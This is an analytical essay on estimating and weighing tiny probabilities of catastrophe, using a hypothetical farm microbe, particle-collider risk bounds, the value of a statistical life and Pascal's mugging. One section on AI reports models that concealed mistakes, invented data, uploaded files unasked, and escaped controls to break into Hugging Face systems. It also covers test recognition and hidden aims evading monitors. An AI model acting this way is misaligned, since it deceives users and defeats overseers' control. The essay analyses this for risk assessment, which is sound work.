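A year in which nobody finds the microbe in a ditch is also evidence. Such a year has a 40% chance if the famine is coming and a 94% chance if it isn't, so it lowers the estimate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,350. Finding the microbe would raise the estimate tenfold, but is much less likely. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible new estimates average exactly 1 in 1,000. The average equals the original estimate for any test, so a company that is confident next year's trials will lower its estimate should already have a lower one, or else it is overconfident.

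We can multiply the likelihood ratios of several observations only if each observation adds new information. For example, two farmers' reports of the same ditch count as one piece of evidence.

### What a clean record proves

The company might reply that it has tried the microbe on 1,000 fields and it has never spread from any of them. Surgeons face a similar question about a serious complication that has not yet occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a simple rule. After n patients without a complication, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n, if n is greater than 30.

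The 3 comes from a short calculation. If each trial has a probability p of failure and the trials are independent, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Because of this factor of 3, the Moon's survival supported a bound about three times weaker than the one physicists published for the RHIC collider.

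| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per trial |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

A thousand trials without a failure therefore cannot by themselves support a claim that the chance of failure is 1 in a million. That result would have a 37% chance if the true figure were 1 in 1,000, and a 99.9% chance if it were 1 in a million. Someone who first thought these two figures equally likely should still give 1 in 1,000 a 27% chance. The claim may be true, but the company would need other grounds for it, such as a good theory of how the microbe lives.

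Suppose the company hopes to treat 100,000 fields. The biologists gave a 10% chance that the microbe spreads beyond the treated fields at all. For that estimate to hold, the chance of escape must be about 1 in a million per field, if the fields are independent. The trials do not exclude a chance of 3 in 1,000 per field, and at that rate the company should expect the microbe to escape from about 300 fields. The clean record is therefore compatible with near-certainty that the microbe will spread, and it provides no evidence about whether harvests would then fail.

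### When trials stop being informative

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the situations people care about. If all 1,000 fields were in one region during one dry summer, the company has learned hardly anything about wet summers, and testing more fields in the same place would not help.

The system being tested can also change, as software does with every new version. Suppose an AI system has completed three million tasks without a serious failure, which puts an upper bound of 1 in a million on its failure rate. Its developer then replaces it with a more capable version. A 1% chance that the new version fails once in every 1,000 tasks would alone add 1 in 100,000 to the average failure rate, ten times the old bound. The same calculation applies to the chance that an argument is flawed.

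In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. They divide possible AI catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios while insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. A US government programme already asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect the exercise they propose to calm some fears and raise others, but they accept that it cannot remove the deep uncertainty. Underwriters would still have to rely on judgement, though they would have a longer and better list of scenarios to assess.

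A test can also become too easy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the AI model Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability document released with the model in July, describes a set of research tasks that earlier models failed. Those failures let Anthropic be confident that the models lacked abilities needed to speed up AI research dramatically. Opus 5 beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic no longer relies on them. It bases its judgement mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model, along with measures of how fast the company's research is moving. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, objects that the company is going on "vibes". That is a little unfair, because daily use by experts is evidence, but outsiders cannot easily check it or say how likely the same impressions would be if the model were more capable than Anthropic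 thinks.

The hardest case is a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a system with a dangerous hidden aim has a 90% chance of recognising every test and passing them all. Its chance of a clean record over 1,000 tests is at least 90%, compared with 100% for a harmless system, so a clean record lowers the odds of a hidden aim by at most a tenth. The 3/n rule still gives a correct bound, but only on how often the system misbehaves in tests.

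All the calculations that follow assume that nobody has made the find in the ditch, run the trials or carried out the review, so the microbe's residual risk stays at 1 in 1,000.

### An AI system that hides its aims

We can use the same method on a narrow scenario from AI, in which a system conceals aims that its developers did not intend and later acts on them. It needs four things to happen:

- training leaves the system with a lasting aim that its developers did not intend;
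- the system conceals that aim;
- tests and monitoring fail to reveal it;
- the system acts on the aim and causes a catastrophe before anyone can stop it.

Carlsmith's reasons for expecting such a system to do well in tests were only theoretical when he published them in 2022, but developers have since reported relevant behaviour.

The clearest change is in the evidence that AI systems conceal things. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models in training for GPT-5.6 Sol aimed to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data. Another model made up earnings figures it could not find and, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, presented them as data from the source the user had asked for. An unreleased model put unrelated instructions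 into summaries of its own work, and OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries. The incidents establish that models sometimes hide things from their users, but nobody can turn the 27 into a rate without knowing how many summaries OpenAI searched.

These models were hiding mistakes, which is much weaker evidence that a system has *a lasting aim of its own*. The best evidence on that condition counts against it. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get round restrictions, or to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of responses. It judged that in these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing an independent goal. It also found no malicious actions, evasion of oversight or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test).

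The better the monitoring, the more reassuring it is to find nothing. If it would expose half of all systems with a hidden aim, finding nothing halves the odds that Opus 5 has one. If it would expose only one in ten, the odds fall by a tenth. The 0.01% rate, though small, would allow up to a hundred attempts in a million responses.

The evidence on whether *tests and monitoring would miss* a hidden aim is mixed. Anthropic ran two tests of how well its models can act without being noticed, SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena. Opus 5 went unnoticed more often than some recent models, but less often than an earlier one, Claude Mythos Preview. It also showed signs of recognising tests, though less than some other recent models. Anthropic had used real company code in its tests to make them harder to recognise, and thought such recognition was unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions.

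The OpenAI incidents are evidence in both directions. OpenAI found them, so its checks work to some extent, but not always quickly. Fried and Sabin report that in October and January, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, and Financial Express dates the discovery of one such upload to 25 May. For several months, the known record made the models' behavior look better than it was. The published list also includes only the incidents OpenAI found, a selection effect much like survivorship bias.

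That leaves *a catastrophe that nobody stops in time*, which still has only theoretical support. The closest incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their intended controls and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI calls it the most severe event of its kind so far. The models gained access to limited private data, and Fried and Sabin describe no long-hidden aim behind the attack. The incident makes serious harm by an AI system more plausible, but it fell far short of a worldwide catastrophe. Many security experts said that basic precautions could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, partly agreed, but added that the models had improved faster than the company expected.

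### Two readings of the same incidents

Since the scenario occurs only if several conditions hold, stronger evidence for one of them raises the probability of the whole scenario. The hard part is judging how strong the evidence is.

Suppose someone had given these invented probabilities: 20% for a lasting unintended aim, 10% for concealment, 20% for the tests and monitors missing it, and 10% for a catastrophe, each assuming the conditions before it. Multiplied together, they give 1 in 2,500. Now suppose two people read about the models that hid their mistakes.

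One of them thinks a model that hides mistakes would probably hide an aim too. She says there was a 90% chance of seeing such incidents if AI systems with unintended aims would hide those aims, and only a 10% chance if they wouldn't. The other thinks training rewards results that look good, so models will learn to cover up mistakes whether or not they would hide an aim. He puts the same two chances at 90% and 60%.

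| | Before the incidents | Her reading | His reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | | 9 | 1.5 |
| Chance of concealment | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| Chance of the whole scenario | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,750 |

They agree on every reported fact but disagree about how often systems that would never show the strong form of the behaviour, hiding an aim, still show the weak form, hiding a mistake. Researchers could test this by training some systems to have a secret aim that the researchers know, then checking whether the systems that hide mistakes are also the ones that hide the aim.

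His reading fits the published evidence better, because the models mostly seem to have broken rules to complete a task or make their work look better. Even so, his estimate went up. The people with the most reason to change their minds are those who put the chance of concealment near zero because they thought no AI system would hide anything from its users. It would also be a mistake to update only one condition, because if the incidents lead developers to monitor their systems much more closely, the chance of missing a hidden aim could fall enough to cancel the increase.

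### How developers describe the remaining risk

AI developers have had to revise such estimates in public. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In July, it rated the risk of significantly harmful outcomes from misaligned actions by its models as very low, but higher than before Claude Mythos Preview. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm to low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, described the risk as "low rather than very low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

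Anthropic was allowing more for the chance that its earlier argument was wrong, which is a sound reason to raise a low estimate. The next model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the best score so far on the company's main alignment test, which covers thousands of simulated situations. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 22 September, keeps the risk rating at "low" rather than lowering it. That is reasonable if a model with a hidden aim could also have scored well.

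Anthropic states these overall ratings in words, without probabilities, so a reader cannot tell how large the August revision was. If "very low" meant 1 in 10,000 and "low" meant 1 in 1,000, the incidents raised the estimate tenfold. If the words meant 1 in 100 and 1 in 50, the incidents only doubled the estimate, but from a much more worrying starting point.

Anthropic supports the rating in its August report with a set of claims graded in similar words. One is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Another is that, if it did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Reading these words as 2% and 60% gives a 0.8% chance of misalignment that the safeguards would not contain, while reading them as 0.1% and 80% gives 0.02%, forty times less. Neither figure allows for the chance that such a model would never attempt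 anything catastrophic.

Anthropic bases its "very unlikely" estimate on four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training it actually used, and its alignment tests. It claims only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" for each line alone. Together they can justify a stronger conclusion, since four independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 81. But these four may not be independent, because Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken both its alignment tests and its experience with earlier models.

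OpenAI has described the remaining risk without a graded rating. Chen told Fried and Sabin that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "responsibly scale at maximum speed". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover this stage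 of training but not the use of finished models, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They ask developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and to set levels at which this would block further work.

By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, and so depends heavily on security measures that limit what models can do. OpenAI is trying to make a catastrophe less likely even if a model has a hidden aim, and it does not claim to have shown that models have none.

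Outside reviewers have so far provided only limited confirmation of the claims in the September documents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Frontier Design among those who tested the model before release. According to the system card, external testing agreed with Anthropic's own finding that the model remains far from replacing the company's researchers. That finding is about whether the model could do a researcher's job, not whether it has a hidden aim, so the agreement is hardly evidence for the "low" rating on misalignment.

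## Weighing a small probability against a very large loss

The biologists put the chance of famine at 1 in 100,000, and a reader who allows for mistakes in their argument puts it at about 1 in 1,000. Neither figure settles whether the company should sell the microbe, because that also depends on how much the world would lose. Multiplying the probability by the loss gives the expected loss. The famine would kill a billion people, so the two estimates give

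0.00001 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000 deaths

0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 deaths

These are averages, and on either estimate the likeliest outcome is that nobody dies.

The figure is an average, but it is still relevant to a microbe that will be released only once because it also describes the danger to each person. A billion deaths among eight billion people gives everyone a 1 in 8 chance of dying if the famine comes, and so a 1 in 8,000 chance overall. A product that gave every person on Earth a separate 1 in 8,000 chance of a fatal allergy would be equally dangerous to any one person. It would also kill about a million people, and it is hard to imagine a regulator approving it.

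### The 120 deaths

Kent calculated the expected deaths allowed by risk bounds for the RHIC collider, using the world population at the time of six billion. Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 in 100 million on the chance of destroying the Earth allows up to 120 expected deaths. The weakest of Busza and colleagues' bounds, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000.

A typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year is also about 2 in 100 million, and hardly anyone worries about that. Kent therefore asks instead whether the experiment would have been authorised if it were certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, perhaps through a radiation hazard. He thinks the government clearly would not have authorised it, and guesses that most people would accept no more than about ten deaths.

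He uses risk aversion to compare certain deaths with a gamble. Risk-averse people prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss, which is why they buy insurance even though insurers expect to profit. He assumes that each further death is at least as bad for society as the one before. A disaster that kills six billion people is then at least 50 million times as bad as one that kills 120, so a 1 in 50 million chance of it is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

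Some people would still prefer the gamble because it will almost certainly kill nobody. Calling the 120 deaths "certain" also makes the comparison more shocking. Governments approve tunnels and motorways knowing that accidents will probably kill someone, although most of the victims chose to work or drive there. But anyone who accepts the gamble and rejects the 120 deaths for these reasons has to think that killing everyone is less bad, per death, than an ordinary disaster, which is hard to believe when nobody would be left to recover from it.

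De Rújula, who led CERN's panel on the question, called this kind of multiplication "absurd." He was right if he meant that RHIC was not expected to kill 120 people, because the probability is only an upper bound, and so is the product. But the product is still the right figure to look at when someone claims that the bound alone makes the experiment safe. Kent says that calling the risk negligible on that basis would require expected deaths far below one, and therefore a probability far below 1.6 in 10 billion.

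### From radioactive waste to 10⁻²²

Kent then compared RHIC with a risk that officials already regulated. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below 1 in a million per year. Kent assumes a typical accident would kill about five of these people, so the limit works out to 0.000005 expected deaths per year. Dividing that by the world's population of six billion gives a limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per year on the probability of killing everyone, and he argues that risk aversion should make it lower still.

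This step assumes that the board cared about the total number of deaths. If it instead wanted to limit each person's risk, the same rule would allow everyone on Earth to face a risk of 1 in a million per year, a billion times Kent's limit.

The 10⁻¹⁵ limit counts only people now alive. To include future generations, he multiplies ten billion people by the billion years the Earth has left, then divides by 100 years per life:

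10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷ lives

That is ten million times the present population, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² per year. Kent calls the calculation crude, and it rests on several assumptions:

- humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting as long as the Earth;
- the population stays at about ten billion;
- life stays at least as good overall as it is now;
- people live for about 100 years, or longer lives count in proportion;
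- nobody settles other planets;
- a future life matters as much as a present one.

Misjudging humanity's prospects changes the limit less than one might expect. If the chance of lasting that long is only 1%, the limit rises to 10⁻²⁰. The last assumption matters far more. Kent supports it by noting that the radiation board wanted people in the future to have at least as much protection as people today. But the board was trying to prevent cancer in people who will exist, and its rule does not imply that it is a loss if people never exist. Kent admits that it is difficult to say who would bear that loss.

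As a test, he suggests asking whether a disaster that kills everyone would be far worse than one that kills almost everyone and leaves the planet habitable. Immediate deaths would be nearly equal, so anyone who answers yes must place a high value on something else, such as future lives, while those who answer no have no reason to accept the 10⁻²² limit.

### Are the limits too strict?

One criticism is that these limits ignore benefits, which are the only reason to take a risk. Kent replies that this does not affect the argument about 120 deaths, because people who would refuse to let RHIC kill 120 people have already taken its scientific value into account. He accepts that the criticism has some force against the 10⁻¹⁵ limit. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in a billion chance of leading to a discovery that saves a million lives. On average it saves 0.001 lives, which is over 150 times the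 expected deaths from a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of killing everyone. A fixed limit could therefore forbid an experiment that saves more lives than it takes, on average. However, an experimenter who uses the benefits to justify the risk can no longer call it negligible.

A related complaint is that such strict limits would stop progress and make life unliveable. Kent wants to see specific examples before accepting this. For RHIC, he thinks more theoretical work and some cautious early experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bounds a great deal. But the complaint is stronger than he allows, because safety arguments can be wrong. An argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw can establish a risk below 10⁻²² only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 10⁻¹⁹, and hardly anyone could defend such a figure for a new technology. The limit therefore cannot serve as a test that every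 experiment has to pass, though it may describe how much the loss matters.

Others say that people have many values besides survival, and happily take risks for pleasure. Kent calls this arguable, but points out that policymakers count lives because more people agree on the value of lives than on most other values. A climber who risks her own life also differs from a laboratory that risks everyone's.

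Several people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a further defence, the "asteroid test", which allows an experiment if it adds less risk of extinction than large asteroids pose. Kent puts the asteroid risk at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year. He objects that an industry killing 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by saying that far more die of natural causes. People may also be able to deflect asteroids, so they need not simply accept the natural risk. Kent is right that one danger does not excuse another, and the comparison is more useful for deciding which danger to work on first.

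### What officials pay to prevent a death

To compare deaths with money, officials use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount they assign to a reduction in risk that would prevent one death on average. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, compared with $9.1 million for 2012. Suppose a safer road junction spares each of 100,000 drivers a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. It prevents one death on average, so it is worth $14.2 million, or $142 per driver. The $142 is the value of a small reduction in risk, not a price at which anyone would agree to die. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that people make similar trade-offs between money and risk when they choose jobs and products.

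At this price, removing the whole risk from the microbe would be worth $142 billion using the biologists' estimate and $14.2 trillion using the residual risk. Removing a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing five people is worth $71 a year, so a limit derived from the radiation standard is much stricter than one derived from road safety would be.

One reason the official figure may not scale up to a catastrophe is that it is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks, and people can't pay more than they have. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses $10 million per life, which makes avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 per person. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) compares this with US GDP per person of around $86,000. For a 100% chance of death, the same formula gives $10 million per person, which most people don't have.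 This is less of a problem for the microbe, where each person's 1 in 8,000 risk comes to $1,775, although many people in poor countries could not pay even that.

Second, the figure is for one person's death in a society that carries on. If everyone died, nobody would be left to raise children, remember the dead or continue what they had started. Multiplying $14.2 million by eight billion leaves this out, so the total probably understates the loss.

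Officials do not always use such figures. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a money value on the health effects of rules on fine particles and ozone. The Trump administration argued that single estimates without ranges imply more knowledge than the agency has. A spokeswoman said the agency would still consider the effects on health. But it will keep estimating the costs to industry, and when only one side of a comparison has a number, it is easy to treat the other as zero. If the estimates are too precise, the agency could publish ranges instead.

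### Counting only people now alive

Counting future generations greatly increases the expected loss in the RHIC calculation. At Dar and colleagues' bound, the expected loss is 120 lives if only people alive now are counted, and two billion if Kent's figure of 10¹⁷ future lives is included.

Counting future lives makes little difference to the microbe case if the famine leaves billions of survivors who could have descendants. But if such a famine had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to human extinction, the microbe's chance of causing extinction would be 1 in a million. The expected loss of future lives would then be 100 billion, which is 100,000 times the million expected deaths from the famine. The result would depend almost entirely on the chance that a famine leads to extinction, which the biologists never studied.

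Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object to basing policy on such totals. They argue that following one prominent argument from longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, would require governments to impose extreme burdens on people now alive to reduce the risk of extinction. They say that democratic governments cannot use this argument as a guide, but that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on it.

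When the risk is not tiny, the benefit to people alive today can be enough to justify spending to reduce it. Jones points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the cases he models, it can be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI, even with no value placed on future generations, though this depends on how well the spending works. At a risk of 10⁻¹⁵, protecting people alive today would justify very little spending, and the danger could seem important only if future generations were counted.

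### Big bang, low bar

Price's rule, that a worse disaster must be less probable before anyone can safely ignore it, has a simple basis in expected loss. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, it is worth taking when the probability p satisfies

p × L > C

or p > C / L. When the loss is a thousand times larger, the probability needed to justify the same precaution is a thousand times smaller.

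Price's criticism of the editors of *Nature* depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Hospitals test many people with mild chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse. Courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Price argues that wrongly dismissing a threat to humanity would do so much harm that the burden of proof falls more heavily on those who dismiss it. He notes that prominent AI researchers, including Stuart Russell, have raised the concern, and doubts that *Nature* had assembled comparable expertise on the other side.

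The unequal burden of proof should apply to decisions but not to beliefs. A doctor can order a heart test without thinking that the patient is probably having a heart attack. Anyone who raises their estimate of a disaster's probability because it would be terrible, and then multiplies that estimate by the size of the loss, counts the loss twice. Price mostly avoids this mistake, but he comes close to it when he advises scepticism towards experts who dismiss the danger. Their evidence deserves the same scrutiny as anyone else's, although it has to support a much lower probability before others can safely do nothing.

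Price bases his acceptable level of risk on commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in 10 million has a serious accident. He suggests this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. With eight billion people at stake, that bound allows 800 expected deaths, and it is five times higher than the RHIC bound that Kent rejected. If a serious accident kills 200 people, a flight causes only 0.00002 expected deaths. To match that figure with eight billion lives at stake, the probability of catastrophe would have to be 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is close to Kent's limit from radiation policy. Price also doesn't specify a period, and a risk of 1 in 10 million per year is very different from the same risk each time a developer releases a system.

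### The cost of false alarms

Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that talk of all-powerful AI encourages nations to compete for it, attracts investment, weakens arguments for regulation and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Academic ethicists quoted in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* also complain that such talk draws attention away from present risks. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say they take long-term risks seriously but find weaknesses in the extreme positions that they think undermine effective governance.

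These harms are real and belong in C. If the editors are right about competition, a false alarm could even make a catastrophe more likely. Price and Connelly (2023) reply in *Nature and the Machines* that people can worry about two things at once, and that neglecting a present harm can leave society less able to handle a later one. That is true, but raising the alarm still does some harm, which has to be weighed against the expected loss.

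A harder problem is that anyone can invent a disaster that would kill everyone. Suppose a study costs $14.2 million, the value of one statistical life, and has a 10% chance of preventing the disaster if it is coming. With eight billion lives at stake, the study is worth doing if the disaster's probability exceeds 1 in 800 million. Many invented disasters might pass that test, and studying 10,000 of them would cost $142 billion.

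A regulator can avoid most of this work by having an expert check each story briefly first. The expert might need only an afternoon to see that a story has no plausible mechanism or breaks a known law of nature, and only the stories that survive need a longer study. Price likewise says that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He adds that the problem hardly applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Carlsmith, for example, estimates 5% to 10%.

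Expert screening works less well if the storyteller can also make the loss as large as he likes. With 10¹⁷ future lives at stake, the same study would be worth doing at a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, and no expert could be confident that a story's probability is lower than that. Price's rule cannot settle whether to ignore such a probability, because its threshold falls without limit as the loss grows.

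### Investigate, pay or stop

A danger may justify investigation but not an expensive safeguard, or a safeguard but not stopping the activity that causes it. People often treat these three choices as one decision. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) discusses a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. It argues that if the signatories think existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once, and the researchers should stop trying to make the systems safe. That would follow if they thought extinction was likely and imminent. But if they think it is possible but improbable, or some years away, safety research can be a sensible response.

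The decisions involve different losses, so each requires a different probability of catastrophe to justify it. In the microbe example, suppose that a study costs $14.2 million, as above. Engineers could also add a gene that makes the microbe less likely to survive outside treated fields, at a cost of $14.2 billion, or 1,000 statistical lives. Suppose too that the microbe would save 50,000 lives by improving harvests, and that those lives would be lost if a regulator banned it.

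| Decision | Cost, in lives | Effect on the risk of famine | Worth it if the probability of famine is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 1 | 10% chance of preventing a famine that would otherwise come | 1 in 100 million |
| Add the safeguard | 1,000 | Halves the risk | 1 in 500,000 |
| Ban the microbe | 50,000 | Removes the risk | 1 in 20,000 |

If the risk is 1 in 100,000, as the biologists estimate, the regulator should pay for the study and the safeguard but let the company sell the microbe. If it is the residual risk of 1 in 1,000, a ban is also justified, because even with the safeguard there would be 500,000 expected deaths, ten times the lives the better harvests would save. A temporary ban might be better than a permanent one, since fewer people would die for lack of the better harvests and researchers would have time to find out whether the danger is real.

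Ord and colleagues hold that when a great many lives are at risk, it is morally imperative to examine the danger and look for ways to reduce it. This supports the study and a search for safeguards, but justifying a ban also requires an argument about what people would lose under it. The company makes the opposite mistake if it says that the microbe needs no more research because it is not dangerous enough to ban.

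Kent recommends that people agree on acceptable levels of risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that the debate include experts with no stake in it. In the microbe example, the regulator would publish the 1 in 20,000 threshold before seeing the biologists' report. The company could still dispute the estimate, but it could not choose a threshold its product was sure to pass.

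## Whether some probabilities are too small to count

Under Price's rule, a larger possible loss justifies a precaution at a smaller probability. Anyone can name a large number, so the rule seems to give priority to the largest threat, even if nobody finds it credible.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, turned this objection into a story. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, 7.6 trillion layers high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. Even if you give the threat a probability with millions of zeros after the decimal point, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 gives an expected number of deaths practically as large as 3↑↑↑↑3.

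Yudkowsky was worried about a common rule for assigning probabilities, which makes a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest description is. Adding one more arrow to the number in the stranger's threat barely lengthens the description but makes the loss enormously larger, so the loss grows much faster than the rule lowers the probability. He feared that an AI built to follow the rule strictly would take the threat seriously, where a person would dismiss it.

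Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, used smaller numbers. His victim is Blaise Pascal, who had argued that the chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth betting on God. The money in Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. A mugger who has forgotten his gun claims to come from the Seventh Dimension, and offers to repay the wallet with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is

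10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days

for the price of one. He can find no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

The kind of reply given for the dropped pencil, here that refusing is as likely to bring the reward as paying, works only if the two chances are exactly equal. A reader of Yudkowsky's post points out that people keep their word more often than they would by chance. Pascal tries a better answer. He gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would pay back ten times the money, but a much lower chance that he would pay back 2,000 times. If the probability falls faster than the promise grows, a bigger promise is worth less. The mugger gets round this by claiming unlimited powers, since anyone who could deliver ten quadrillion happy days could presumably deliver a thousand quadrillion.

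Pascal could not rely on the averages working out over many decisions, which is how people often defend expected value. If a new mugger stopped him every second, he would wait about 300 million years, on average, for one who kept his promise. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes a case in which the long run is a reason not to follow expected value. Every fifty years Satan offers to flip a coin. Heads brings an unimaginable number of happy planets, and tails brings fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth. The coin is so biased that, over 20 million offers, the chance of even one head is 1 in 10 to the power of a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros). The prize is large enough that expected value favours accepting every offer, but the almost certain result of doing so is a billion years of agony.

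The story also works without magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks for a pint, and his argument uses only plausible claims about how long humanity might last and the minute chance that an everyday act affects its future.

However, the mugger's argument works only if the possible loss or prize can be very large. A famine cannot kill more than the eight billion people now alive, and at Pascal's probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, even all of their deaths amount to less than a millionth of an expected death. With Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives, the same probability gives an expected loss of ten lives, and a storyteller who adds other galaxies can make that loss as large as he likes.

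### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends this rule, which we will call small-probability discounting. He argues that people who always follow expected value will, in some situations, very probably end up poor and near death for no good reason. He concludes that people should ignore possibilities below some threshold when making decisions, however much is at stake. The philosopher Nicholas Smith has defended a similar view. Neither view breaks Cromwell's rule, because a person can still believe that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10 quadrillion, and revise that estimate when evidence arrives, while ignoring that chance when deciding what to do.

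Regulators do something that looks similar when they call a risk *de minimis*, meaning too small to bother with. Britain's radiation board let the operators of waste sites stop reducing the risk to the most exposed people once it was below 1 in a million per year. At the US price of $14.2 million per death prevented, removing that risk is worth $14.20 a year to each person who bears it, so further work would often cost more than it was worth. A cut-off like this can be a shortcut for multiplying the probability by the loss. It works because the loss is one person's death, whereas Monton's rule applies even if everyone would die.

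The simplest version of that rule fails when every possible result is very unlikely. *How to discount small probabilities* describes a game, adapted from Pruss (2022), in which a computer picks a whole number from −1 to 999,998 at random and pays you that many dollars. You win about half a million dollars on average and can lose at most one dollar. But each result has a probability of 1 in a million, so someone who ignores everything below 1 in 100,000 would ignore them all and have no reason to play.

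A related problem is that the answer depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. The estimated probability is 1 in 100,000 for the biologists' original famine scenario, 3 in 100,000 for the gene-transfer route, and 1.5 in 100,000 for the routes nobody has listed. Suppose the threshold is 4 in 100,000. A regulator who considers the routes separately ignores all of them, but one who considers famine from any cause adds the probabilities, subtracts the 0.5 in 100,000 chance that the first two both happen, gets 5 in 100,000 and has to act. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that rules for ignoring improbable states cannot avoid this dependence.

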